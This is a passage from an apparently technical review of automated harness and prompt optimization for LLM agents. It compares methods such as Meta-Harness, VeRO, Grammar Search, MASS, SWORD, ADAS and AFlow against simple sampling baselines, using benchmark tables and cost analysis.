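| GEPA | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| Best of N | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Meta-Harness, code and scores only | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Meta-Harness, code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Meta-Harness, code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Meta-Harness, OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover can all edit programs, and they differ mainly in how much the optimizer can read about earlier runs. That difference, rather than code search, seems to explain Meta-Harness's 11-point lead over TTT-Discover. The versions of Meta-Harness with less information support this explanation. They could write the same programs as the full version, but without the traces the median fell from 50.0 to 34.6 and the best harness did worse than the best of N independent attempts. Model-written summaries didn't make up for the missing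 traces, perhaps because they left out the details that explain a failure.

The scores overestimate performance on new cases. The best harness scored 56.7% on the search set, while the one Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on the test set. The candidates in each search also build on one another, so a second run might give different medians. Still, a 15-point difference between medians is much larger than the differences among the other methods.

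GEPA, the only prompt optimizer in the comparison, ranks last in the table, but its result is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues don't specify whether it could edit only the prompts or the whole harness. If it edited only prompts, its low score could reflect the narrower edit space, the shorter feedback or both. If it edited the whole harness, the comparison includes no search over prompts alone.

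## Experiments that vary what the optimizer may edit

Few experiments change only what the optimizer may edit and keep the rest of the search fixed. Ursekar and colleagues come close in *VeRO*, where they let one version of an optimizer rewrite the whole harness and limited another to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters.

### The comparison in VeRO

Both versions are the same coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can read the target agent's code, study records of its runs, search the web and consult a library of agent design patterns. The full-editing version can write to the code files. The restricted version can change only the prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, using a tool that finds them in the code. The comparison also includes GEPA, which also uses Sonnet 4.5 and can edit the same parts as the restricted version.

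Each optimizer worked on five tasks, and the target agent always used GPT-4.1 mini. Ursekar and colleagues ran every search three times and allowed eight evaluations per search. Each evaluation runs the agent on a whole set of training or validation questions, so one search involves 400 to 800 agent runs. The table gives percentages averaged over the three searches.

| Task | Seed | Restricted editing | GEPA | Full editing |
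| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (multi-step questions for a general assistant) | 7 | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60 | 60 | 58 | 64 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 87 | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | 38 | 42 | 38 | 55 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 61 | 69 | 66 | 73 |
| Average | 50 | 54 | 54 | 61 |

The optimizer with full editing scored seven points higher than GEPA and the restricted version, neither of which could change the program. Ursekar and colleagues take the similar scores of those two as a sign that the gain came from broader changes to the harness.

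The lead from full editing is uneven across benchmarks. About half of its advantage over GEPA comes from TAU-Bench Retail, and GAIA and Retail together account for more than 80% of its advantage over the restricted version. No optimizer made a real difference on MATH. On GPQA and SimpleQA, full editing led by four to seven points, which could be due to chance because the test sets had only 100 and 80 questions.

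The Retail result is the most convincing in the table because full editing's lead doesn't depend on a single lucky search. The two weaker full-editing searches averaged about 50%, while the best of the three restricted searches reached 43% and GEPA's best reached 42%.

On GAIA, GEPA scored 21% and the restricted version 11%, although both used the same model and could edit the same parts of the agent. The ten-point gap comes from how they search, and it is twice the gap between GEPA and full editing. The GAIA agent also starts without tools, which should strongly favour full editing.

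### How much of the lead comes from the edit space

Ursekar and colleagues later repeated the full-editing searches with budgets of 2 to 32 evaluations. With eight evaluations, as in the main comparison, full editing scored 19.5% on GAIA, below GEPA's 21%. On Retail, its score rose steadily from 41.2% with two evaluations to 52.8% with 32, so with eight it must have been below the 55% of the main comparison. If its SimpleQA score stayed at 73%, full editing would average between 56% and 60% in the repeat, two to six points above the other two optimizers. Ursekar and colleagues didn't rerun the restricted version or GEPA, whose scores might also have changed.

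Selection error probably explains part of the drop on GAIA. GAIA's official test answers are private, so the same 87 questions were used to choose the best version of the agent and to report its score. In the repeat, the experimenters scored the chosen version again, which removes some of the inflation from selecting the highest score.

The two versions of the coding agent differ in little besides their editing tools, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of those tools. But the design library may give more help to the version that can edit code. The library contains advice such as adding verification steps or retrying failed operations, and much of this advice is easier to follow, or only possible to follow, if the optimizer can write code. Some of the benefit of full editing may therefore come from being able to use ideas that people had already written down.

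The finished agents may also differ in how much computation they use. The budget limits the number of evaluations but not the number of model calls an agent makes per question, so full editing can raise a score by making the agent do more work. In a separate experiment by the same team, one of the highest-scoring agents took 108 seconds per question, four times as long as its seed.

Permission to edit everything was not enough on its own. Ursekar and colleagues tested five other optimizers that could rewrite the whole harness:

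| Optimizer with full editing | Model | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VeRO's coding agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 61 |
| The same agent, delegating all code changes to sub-agents | Opus 4.5 | 59 |
| The same agent, delegating all code changes to sub-agents | Sonnet 4.5 | 57 |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools | Sonnet 4.5 | 55 |
| Claude Code without them | Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| VeRO's coding agent, delegating all code changes to sub-agents | GPT-5.2-Codex | 52 |

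The averages range from 52% to 61%, so the choice of optimizer mattered at least as much as the choice between restricted and full editing. Three of the six scored at most about a point higher than restricted editing.

Results also varied widely between individual searches. The study's best Retail score, 72%, came from the delegating agent with Sonnet. That agent averaged 51% on Retail over three searches, so the other two must have averaged about 40%, barely above the seed. A developer who runs only one search could easily get either result.

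### What the optimizers tried

VeRO saves every version of the target agent, so an optimizer's edits can be traced. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each step between evaluations by what the optimizer changed, such as prompts, tools or workflow. After the first step, the variety of changes fell sharply, and the coding agents attempted prompt changes more than half the time in every configuration and on every task. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that the agents fall back on prompt changes when more ambitious ones fail to raise the score.

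There were exceptions. Agents that delegated the code changes to sub-agents tried a wider mix of changes, and optimizers changed tools more often on GAIA, where the seed has no tools. The labels also show only how often an optimizer tried each kind of change, so a single new tool could have raised the score more than a dozen rewritten prompts did.

On Retail, GAIA and SimpleQA, the best version often appeared in the first half of the search, and later versions made only small changes to it. On GAIA, the average score rose from 11.9% with a budget of two evaluations to 19.5% with eight, then fell to 17.0% with 32. Ursekar and colleagues link the fall to the drift towards prompt changes, but each budget was tested with three searches, so the fall could be due to chance.

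More evaluations didn't help on GPQA or MATH. At every budget, scores stayed between 60% and 63% on GPQA and between 89% and 90% on MATH. One MATH search raised its score on the 60 validation problems from 78% to 92% by changing both tools and prompts, with no matching gain on the test problems. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that the target agent's model is the limit. This is plausible for MATH, where the seed already solved 87% of the problems. For GPQA, the flat scores show only that this optimizer didn't find a better harness, and another optimizer might.

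In a smaller experiment on TerminalBench-2, a correct code fix added little to the score. The seed agent, Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 27 of the 89 tasks. It crashed on 11 because the model sometimes wrote tool calls that the program couldn't read. Two of the three searches found and fixed this bug, ending all 11 crashes. But the agent then solved only three of those tasks in one search and one in the other, and failed the rest in different ways. These two searches finished with 30 and 27 passes.

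The remaining search left the main bug in place and finished with 33 passes. It had shortened the system prompt and tool descriptions and reduced the amount of command output that the model reads. A search with restricted editing could have made most of these changes. The difference between 27 and 33 could be chance, since the experiment ran only one search per setting and used the same tasks to guide the search and produce the final scores. The experiment does show that a bug only code search can fix isn't necessarily what keeps the score down.

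### A weak seed and a strong one

Ursekar and colleagues also tested whether full editing can make up for a poor starting program. They built two agents on GPT-4.1 mini. Pawn has four tools, a 25-line prompt and a limit of 20 steps per question. Knight has six tools, including Wikipedia and a tool for reviewing its own work, a 140-line prompt and a limit of 40 steps. It can also read PDF files and spreadsheets. The optimizer could rewrite either agent completely. It ran 16 searches per agent on GAIA training questions, with five evaluations per search. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on GAIA, SimpleQA and FACTS Search, a set of factual questions that require searching.

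| Test set | Pawn, seed | Pawn, best search | Knight, seed | Knight, best search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | 19.5 | 31.0 | 43.7 | 50.6 |
| FACTS Search | 54.7 | 65.2 | 64.7 | 70.3 |
| SimpleQA | 68.9 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 88.9 |

The optimizer could have turned Pawn into Knight, or something very close to it, by adding the missing tools and raising the step limit. The best search added Wikipedia and better error handling, which brought Pawn up to Knight's starting score on FACTS but closed only about half the gap on GAIA. These scores are the best of 16 on each test set, so they are probably a little high. At this budget, a person's choice of starting program made more difference to the GAIA score than anything the optimizer found.

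Letting the optimizer add tools could also lower performance. In one search, it added a complicated verification tool to Pawn that raised the agent's GAIA score by almost six points but lowered its SimpleQA score by 18, because the tool added needless steps to simple questions.

The optimizer's instructions also affected the results. Pawn improved most when the optimizer had the design library and detailed guidance, while Knight did best, on average, when the optimizer had neither. For both agents, instructions that discouraged complex new tools led to more consistent results but lower best results.

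### Transfer to other models

A harness that works only with the model it was tuned for must be retuned for each new model. Ursekar and colleagues ran the best harnesses that the delegating optimizer had found for GPT-4.1 mini with other models, without further changes. The table gives the change from the seed in percentage points for the harnesses Sonnet 4.5 wrote. A dash marks a combination they didn't test.

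| Task | GPT-4.1 mini (original) | GPT-4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | +13 | +7 | – | −6 | +5 | +8 |
| GPQA | +5 | +2 | −5 | – | +4 | −7 |
| SimpleQA | +11 | +2 | – | 0 | – | – |
| TAU-Bench Retail | +34 | +24 | +22 | – | – | – |

The Retail harness kept about two-thirds of its gain with both models. The GAIA harness helped three models and hurt one. On SimpleQA, almost all of the gain disappeared. Some shrinkage is normal even with the same model, because the original figures come from the best of three searches.

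These results don't show whether changes to code transfer better than changes to prompts, because the only harnesses Ursekar and colleagues tested on other models came from searches with full editing. Prompts can also transfer. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also worked well with GPT-4.1 Mini.

### Random search over a grammar

If wider edit spaces are valuable, free code search should beat a search limited to a few ready-made parts. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, using a restricted code search that needs no language model to write its proposals. They took apart four hand-designed agents (step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, Self-Refine and debate) and sorted the pieces by how many answers each takes in and passes on.

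| Takes in | Passes on | Components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One | StepByStep[1], RoleBased[1], SelfCritic[5] |
| One | Several | StepByStep[5], RoleBased[5] |
| Several | Several | Debate[2], MultiSelfCritic[5] |
| Several | One | MajorityVoter, ConsensusBuilder |

The grammar is a set of rules for joining these components. Each one must accept the number of answers that the one before it produces, and the last must return a single answer. Three sequences that the rules allow are:

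```
StepByStep[5] → MajorityVoter                     (self-consistency)
RoleBased[5] → Debate[2] → ConsensusBuilder       (debate)
StepByStep[5] → Debate[2] → MajorityVoter         (a new combination)
```

The rules forbid `StepByStep[5] → SelfCritic[5]` because `SelfCritic` can review only one answer. A program that follows the rules always runs, since people have written and tested the code for each component.

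The search draws sequences at random from the grammar and keeps the one with the best validation score. Purely random draws would seldom include rare components, so the search keeps drawing until it gets a new sequence with one of the least-tested components. Singh and colleagues also tried more sophisticated search methods, including tree search, and found no benefit.

Grammar Search keeps the wording inside each component fixed, so it can't search over prompts, while ADAS can rewrite both the prompts and the program. Singh and colleagues ran Grammar Search and ADAS for 30 iterations each and AFlow for 20, following the defaults. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote the proposals for ADAS and AFlow. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with standard deviations.

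| Benchmark | Debate, hand-designed | AFlow | ADAS | Grammar Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 500 problems | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 1.0 | 80.9 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 65.8 ± 1.1 | 65.7 ± 1.0 | 66.6 ± 1.4 | 67.2 ± 1.6 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 10.4 ± 1.7 | 8.6 ± 1.5 | 8.7 ± 1.3 | 11.1 ± 1.3 |
| GPQA | 44.6 ± 2.5 | 42.8 ± 2.9 | 46.2 ± 2.3 | 46.6 ± 2.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder MMLU questions) | 67.4 ± 1.0 | 65.4 ± 0.8 | 68.5 ± 1.2 | 68.4 ± 0.7 |
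| Average | 53.6 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 55.0 |

Grammar Search leads ADAS by 0.8 points on average, and almost two-thirds of that comes from AIME. On the other four rows the two differ by at most 0.6 points, about one standard deviation or less. The AIME difference is too large to be noise from repeated runs, because each score averages 30 runs. But the difference amounts to about three of the 133 problems, and the hand-designed debate agent scored almost as well without any search.

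The standard deviations also leave out variation between searches. They measure how much one finished agent's score changes from run to run, but a second search might have found a different agent. The results are best treated as a tie between Grammar Search and ADAS. A tie still counts against the argument for free code search, since a random draw from a handful of fixed parts did as well as a language model that could write any program.

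The meta-agent, GPT-4.1 mini, is a small and weak model, which limits how far this conclusion generalizes. Of the ADAS programs it wrote, 23% failed to run or got every validation question wrong. A stronger coding model would probably waste fewer attempts and might make better use of the freedom to write code. The tasks also favour the grammar. They are single questions that need no tools, so writing new code has little benefit, and the grammar's components already included the best-known ways to arrange several answers.

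Singh and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that Grammar Search cuts costs by about 12%. A working ADAS program cost $10.25 to write and validate, while a Grammar Search program cost $8.37, or 18% less. But broken ADAS programs cost only $1.21 each, so the average ADAS attempt cost about $8.17, slightly less than a Grammar Search attempt. The main advantage of Grammar Search is that 30 attempts give 30 working programs, compared with about 23 for ADAS. Its programs were also half as long, which makes them easier to read.

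AFlow's result shows how much these comparisons depend on who runs them. In the AFlow paper, ADAS solved 35.4% of the hardest MATH problems and finished far behind AFlow. Here ADAS solved 66.6% and beat AFlow. Both papers ran the agents on GPT-4o mini and used test sets of the same size from the same level of MATH. They used different models to write the programs and graded answers differently, but a gap this large suggests that at least one of the ADAS runs went wrong.

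### Prompts before topology

Grammar Search froze the prompts and varied the structure. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, varied both in alternation, with a system called MASS. Its building blocks are voting among parallel answers, reflection (criticizing and revising an answer), debate, summarizing, and running code. MASS has three stages:

1. Tune the prompt of a single agent. Then add each block in its smallest form, such as two agents and one debater, and tune the prompts inside it. Record how much the block helps.
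2. Choose a topology. Draw ten combinations at random, favouring the blocks that helped, and keep the one with the best validation score.
3. Tune all the prompts in the chosen topology together.

MIPRO does the prompt tuning, with up to three demonstrations per agent. In the second stage, the chance that a draw includes block *i* depends on its influence *I*ᵢ, the validation score with the block divided by the score of the single tuned agent:

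```
p_i = exp(I_i / 0.05) / Σ_j exp(I_j / 0.05)
```

If debate raises the score by 3%, voting leaves it unchanged and reflection lowers it by 2%, their chances of being selected are about 52%, 29% and 19%. MASS keeps the search small by always arranging the blocks in the same order and using at most ten agents.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, MASS averaged 78.8% over eight benchmarks in maths, reading and coding. The hand-designed debate agent averaged 70.3% and ADAS 69.7%, at a similar cost per question. Zhou and colleagues say ADAS did poorly because its meta-agent kept proposing complicated topologies without improving the prompts.

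They conclude that prompts are a major influence on performance and that only a few topologies help. On HotPotQA, for example, adding debate to a tuned single agent raised its score by about three points, while the other blocks had no effect or lowered it. On MATH, a single agent with a tuned prompt was more accurate for the same number of tokens per question than agents with default prompts that used voting, reflection or debate. Voting with the tuned prompt did better still. This comparison counts only the tokens used to answer questions, not the tokens used for tuning.

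The gains by stage are harder to interpret because they don't cleanly separate the contribution of prompts from that of structure. A single agent with default prompts averaged 65.3%. Going by the rounded gains that Zhou and colleagues report, tuning its prompt brought the average to about 68%, and the best tuned block raised it by another six points. The topology search then added three points and the final prompt tuning two. The six-point gain includes both prompt tuning and the choice of the best block for each task, which is a change of topology.

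MATH and DROP allow a better comparison because MASS chose plain voting for both, which is the same structure as self-consistency. The difference between the last two columns on these benchmarks is therefore mostly due to the prompts.

| Benchmark | One call, default prompt | Voting, default prompt | Voting, tuned by MASS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 71.7 | 77.3 (nine answers) | 84.7 (nine answers) |
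| DROP (F1) | 70.6 | 74.1 (nine answers) | 90.5 (five answers) |

On MATH, voting added 5.6 points and the prompts added 7.3. On DROP, the prompts added 16 points even though MASS used fewer answers. Part of the DROP gain probably came from formatting answers as the scoring requires. AFlow, whose log of past answers helps it fix formatting errors, reached 88.9% on DROP.

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, agents using voting, reflection or debate with default prompts scored between 63% and 70%. MASS scored 86.5% with an agent that runs its code on the public test cases and revises it up to four times. Running the code requires a tool that the default agents lacked and that people had included among the building blocks. The prompts also changed, so the whole gain can't be credited to the tool.

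The test sets contain only 100 or 200 questions, and the reported deviations again come from repeated runs of one finished agent. The gains of seven points or more on MATH, DROP and MBPP are too large for these limitations to matter much. MASS scored five points below ADAS on one reading benchmark, MuSiQue, when both used the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Joint and separate search

A topology that works badly with generic prompts may work well once its prompts are tuned. An optimizer that settles the structure first could discard it too soon. Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*, compared four ways of dealing with this, using a system called SWORD. It builds workflows from two to eight agents, each with one of eight fixed roles such as analyser, planner or critic. In each of five rounds, SWORD does the following:

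1. It scores four workflows on 30 training examples.
2. It keeps the best two and rewrites their agents' prompts, using written criticism of the example on which the workflow did worst, much as TextGrad does.
3. It replaces the other two with new workflows, which a model proposes after reading the scores and feedback.

The workflows had to predict the star ratings in online reviews and the daily share of people wearing masks in a simulated epidemic. All four methods used GPT-5.4 mini and the same ten random seeds. The figures are average errors, measured in stars for the ratings and as a share of people for mask wearing, so lower is better.

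| What the search changes | Ratings | Mask wearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and workflow together | 0.257 | 0.0217 |
| Prompts only | 0.301 | 0.0232 |
| Workflow only | 0.456 | 0.0686 |
| Workflow first, then prompts | 0.510 | 0.1795 |

Prompt search did much better on average than workflow search, and almost as well as the joint method. According to the abstract, the joint method achieves significant gains over all three alternatives, but only four of the six comparisons are statistically significant. Its advantage over prompt search is not significant on ratings, and on mask wearing it is significant but only 0.15 percentage points. The joint method had lower error than prompt search in eight of ten seeds on ratings and nine of ten on mask wearing, so it probably helps a little.

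Choosing the workflow first and then tuning its prompts did surprisingly worse than workflow search alone. Tuning the prompts must have done harm in some seeds, as Nair and colleagues acknowledge. On mask wearing, four seeds had errors close to those of the joint method, while two had the same very large error, 0.4194. The identical errors suggest that both workflows had broken down and were giving the same constant answer. If so, the result reflects a fault in how this method updates prompts and is only weak evidence about staged search in general. An optimizer that kept the old prompts whenever the new ones scored worse would avoid most such failures.

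Nair and colleagues name MASS as an example of the staged approach, but their staged version leaves out the prompt tuning that MASS does before it chooses a topology. Zhou and colleagues found that topology search did worse on HotPotQA without this earlier tuning. Both studies are therefore evidence that choosing a structure before tuning the prompts is risky, but they don't show that prompts and structure have to change in the same loop.

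Nair and colleagues also observe that the best workflow changed during the search in every seed, and argue that better prompts had altered the ranking of the workflows. The changes are weak evidence for this, because many of the new leaders were newly proposed workflows and some led by only 1 or 2%. With 30 examples per score, noise alone would often change which workflow scores highest.

The same paper also tests SOCIA-∇, which writes an ordinary Python program to make the predictions. Nair and colleagues re-ran it with GPT-5.4 mini. On ratings, only one attempt in eight produced a working program, but that program's error was 0.228, lower than SWORD's average. On mask wearing, the one working program predicted that nearly everyone would wear a mask and had an error of 0.555. One successful run per task is too few to compare accuracy, but the failures show that code generation can be unreliable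 with a small model.

SWORD's workflow search can only rearrange model calls. It can't add a tool, a memory or a new source of information, so its small advantage over prompt search doesn't show whether such additions would help. In VeRO, the large gains from full editing came on GAIA and Retail, where the agent has to use tools over many steps.

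## Comparisons with simple methods at equal cost

Extra model calls may explain some of code search's lead over OPRO, and over restricted editing in VeRO. Running the example agent five times and returning the most common answer would probably raise its score too, and this requires no search. Testing whether a search found anything better requires comparing its agent with a simple method that uses the same amount of computation.

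Prompt search usually can't add calls, so it needs this check less often, though demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning make each call more expensive.

For comparison, experimenters mostly use two simple methods that don't change the harness. Parallel sampling makes several independent attempts at a task and picks one by a vote (self-consistency), by asking the model to choose, or by running tests. In sequential refinement, the model reads a record of the previous attempt before making the next one.

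### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money once, while the agent it finds costs money on every task. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, therefore write the total cost of handling *n* tasks as *C*₀ + *n* × *c*, where *C*₀ covers writing and evaluating all the candidates and *c* is the cost of one task. They compare agents by the cost of each right answer. If the old agent costs *c*_old per task and gets a share *a*_old right, the new agent catches up when

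```
(C0 + n × c_new) / (n × a_new) = c_old / a_old

so   n = C0 / ( c_old × a_new / a_old − c_new )
```

Suppose a search costs $40, close to the reported price of one AFlow search, and each model call costs 0.3 cents. The example agent makes three calls per question, which cost 0.9 cents. If it answers 60% of questions correctly, each right answer costs 1.5 cents. A prompt search that raises accuracy to 75% without making the calls more expensive lowers this to 1.2 cents and pays for itself after about 17,800 questions. A code search that reaches 75% with five calls per question never pays for itself, because each right answer costs 2 cents, more than the original 1.5, even without counting the search. By this measure, a search can pay for itself only if it raises accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the cost per question.

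The measure undervalues accurate agents because it leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. If each right answer is worth 10 cents to the developer, the five-call agent earns 1.5 cents more per question and costs 0.6 cents more to run, so the search pays for itself after about 4,400 questions. But the developer could instead use the two extra calls to sample the final answer twice more and take a vote among the three. If voting gets 70% of the questions right, the search adds only five points and needs 8,000 questions to recover its cost. If voting gets 75% right, the search never recovers its cost, because the agent it found is no more accurate.

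### What a meta-agent gains from earlier designs

El and colleagues tested ADAS-style searches on the four question-answering benchmarks used by Hu and colleagues. They varied what the meta-agent reads before it writes a new agent. In the cumulative version, which follows the original method, it reads every earlier design. In the parallel version, it reads only the seven agents in the starting library, so it can't learn from its own attempts. In the evolutionary version, it reads the seven best agents so far. The table gives the test score of the agent that did best on the training questions, averaged over three searches.

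| Benchmark | Best starting agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

A meta-agent that read all its earlier designs did worse than one that ignored them. About 70% of the difference comes from MGSM, the only benchmark where the gap is clearly larger than the variation between searches. On the training questions, the top ten agents from the evolutionary version averaged 54.8, against 53.2 for the parallel version, which proposes each design independently. The evolutionary version had no advantage on the test questions, though El and colleagues conclude that it improves performance.

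This agrees with the Meta-Harness experiments, in which a coding agent that could read earlier code and scores, but no records of runs, did worse than the best of several independent attempts. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search for solutions to research problems. With a fixed number of attempts, adding OpenEvolve's components one at a time to a simple best-of-N search did not consistently help, and the complete system did worse than stripped-down versions.

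A search also produces many agents that nobody uses. If they were good at different questions, a developer could send each question to the most suitable agent. El and colleagues found that the agents tended to answer the same questions correctly. They measured this overlap with cosine similarity, which exaggerates it for good agents. If two agents make unrelated errors, their similarity is 0.75 when each answers 75% of questions correctly, but only 0.30 when each answers 30% correctly. A second measure without this bias showed similar trends. The parallel version's agents together solved the most questions, counting a question as solved if at least one agent answered it correctly, so ignoring earlier designs also led to more variety.

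The designed agents cost more per question than the starting ones, and those from the original, cumulative search cost the most. Only the parallel search ever recovered its cost, after about 15,000 questions on DROP and on MMLU. Even on MGSM, where the parallel search raised accuracy by about a third, the cost per question must have risen by at least the same proportion.

### Self-consistency against automatic design

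*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared self-consistency, a majority vote over five answers, with six systems that design teams of agents automatically, including ADAS and AFlow. The models were newer than those El and colleagues' benchmarks were built for, and the tasks were harder. The table shows each method's accuracy with GPT-5 in percent, with its total cost, including search, in brackets.

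| Benchmark | One call | Self-consistency | AFlow | ADAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA-Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 87.1 ($7) | 87.4 ($46) | 84.1 ($275) | 85.2 ($832) |
| HLE-Maths (research-level maths) | 29.9 ($34) | 33.9 ($116) | 32.7 ($785) | 34.6 ($847) |
| SWE-Bench Lite (real software bugs) | 43.9 ($15) | 57.1 ($286) | 39.1 ($998) | 27.2 ($125) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents) | 83.3 ($13) | 83.9 ($67) | 75.8 ($190) | 67.6 ($650) |
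| SMFR (calculations from share prices) | 48.5 ($147) | 57.0 ($478) | 56.9 ($901) | 20.2 ($427) |

Self-consistency averaged 63.9%, a single call 58.6%, AFlow 57.7% and ADAS 47.0%. ADAS cost less than self-consistency on two benchmarks, but on both of them a single call scored higher and cost even less. MAS-Orchestra, which uses a trained model to decide which kinds of agent to use for each question, was the clearest exception among the other systems. On SMFR it scored six points above self-consistency at 1.9 times the cost. MAS-Zero, which designs a new team for every question, scored 38.2% on HLE-Maths, four points above self-consistency, but at eleven times the cost.

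The experiment treats the two searches somewhat unfairly. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best score from several sets of runs for the single call and self-consistency, but averages for the other methods. To save money, they also cut ADAS from 30 iterations to between 5 and 15 on four of the five benchmarks with GPT-5. Both searches chose their agents on 32 validation questions, or 16 for SMFR. Chance alone moves a score by up to 9 points with 32 questions and 12 points with 16. These choices could explain the small gaps on GPQA-Diamond, but are unlikely to explain ADAS's 16-point loss on BrowseComp-Plus, most of which it would have avoided by returning a plain single call.

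To find which parts of the designs helped, Jwalapuram and colleagues then sorted the agents that ADAS wrote for GPQA-Diamond by the patterns in their code, such as voting, checking or combining answers. Agents that contained self-consistency averaged 82.2%, 1.3 points above the average of all agents, and more specialized collaboration patterns made almost no difference. Of 14 finished AFlow workflows, seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Four of those seven scored below self-consistency, perhaps because they sampled three answers instead of five.

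The AFlow result is partly due to the set-up. Jwalapuram and colleagues gave AFlow only three operators: a call with any prompt, a call with step-by-step reasoning, and an ensemble. A workflow made from these can hardly do more than repeated sampling unless AFlow writes the rest of the code itself. The ADAS difference of 1.3 points is small, and it comes from comparing different agents rather than from removing the vote from one of them. The evidence suggests that voting was the most useful thing these searches found, but it supports more weakly the claim that nothing else in the designs mattered.

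A much better program was available for SMFR, and Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote it by hand. Each SMFR question contains price tables for several companies and a list of trades by up to six investors, and asks, for example, which investor could have been first to reach a 1% profit. In the hand-written agent, one model call extracts the names, targets and rules from the question. Python code then handles each investor separately, using one kind of model call to look up prices and another to do the calculations, and compares the results at the end. With GPT-5, this agent scored 96.5%, almost 40 points above self-consistency, and cost $555 instead of $478. With GPT-4o, it brought no improvement because the model kept making mistakes in lookups and arithmetic.

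Code search could in principle have produced this agent, because it consists of a few prompts and some Python, but neither ADAS nor AFlow came close to it. Being able to write code helped a lot on this task, but only for people who understood how to divide the task up.

### Comparisons at equal token cost

Jwalapuram and colleagues did not match the budgets exactly, since self-consistency was usually cheaper. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for interpreting such comparisons. If a simple method costs no more than a complex system and scores at least as well, the added complexity is not justified. To show a gain, the complex system has to beat a simple method that costs at least as much. In 51 of 105 comparisons from Jwalapuram and colleagues, a simple baseline was both more accurate and cheaper.

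*PACE* applies the same reasoning to nine published studies of systems in which several agents communicate. Five of them together contain 318 cases with scores for a team, a single call and a set of sampled answers. The team beat the single call in 123 cases, but in 53 of these it did not beat the sampled answers. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single call were clearly larger than chance. On average, the teams scored 5.1 points below sampled baselines and 1.2 points below baselines with a matched budget, such as the same number of reasoning tokens.

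Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, and one is *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* itself, so these averages don't describe the whole field or provide fully independent support. Many of the teams are also hand-designed, but they are relevant to code search because ADAS starts from debate and similar arrangements and often rewrites them.

Matching the number of agents, or even the number of calls, is not enough to make costs equal, because agents in a debate also read each other's messages. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

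```
K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r
```

independent answers. Here *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the prompt it reads. Five agents and three rounds make 15 calls. If *r* is 0.2, the debate costs as much as 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.2 = 23 independent answers, so a comparison with a five-answer vote would give it more than four times the budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran this debate with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. The debate scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 answers. A vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference is within the margin of error, but the result rules out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points. A second arrangement, in which one layer of calls receives the answers of another, scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

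Voting is a poor baseline when the agents have different information. In another test, each of five agents received only part of the evidence. Debate got 18.2% right, while a vote over 30 separate answers got 1.0% using nearly the same number of tokens. Both scored below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. A single call that received all the evidence got 92.5% right using 777 tokens.

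### Tasks with tools and newer optimizers

Supporters of code search can reply that these are the wrong tests. Most of the tasks are reasoning questions that an agent answers without tools, while the large gains from full editing in VeRO came on tasks with many tool calls. ADAS and AFlow also date from 2024 and give the optimizer far less information than later systems do. This objection applies fully to El and colleagues and to the Llama experiment in *PACE*. It applies only partly to Jwalapuram and colleagues, who included software bugs and document research but say they did not test tool use in settings such as complex command-line environments. The *PACE* audit includes 18 comparisons by Kim and colleagues on software and terminal tasks, where teams scored 4.2 points below single agents with the same step limit, but no optimizer designed those teams.

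Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, avoid both objections. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks on which Lee and colleagues tested Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Their optimizer was Agentic Harness Engineering, a 2026 system that reads records of runs and can edit prompts, tools, memory and the code between them. The seed had a single tool for running shell commands. Every method could make five attempts per task:

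- Parallel sampling and sequential refinement used all five with the seed harness.
- Harness evolution ran one attempt at every task, revised a harness that all the tasks share, and repeated this for five rounds.
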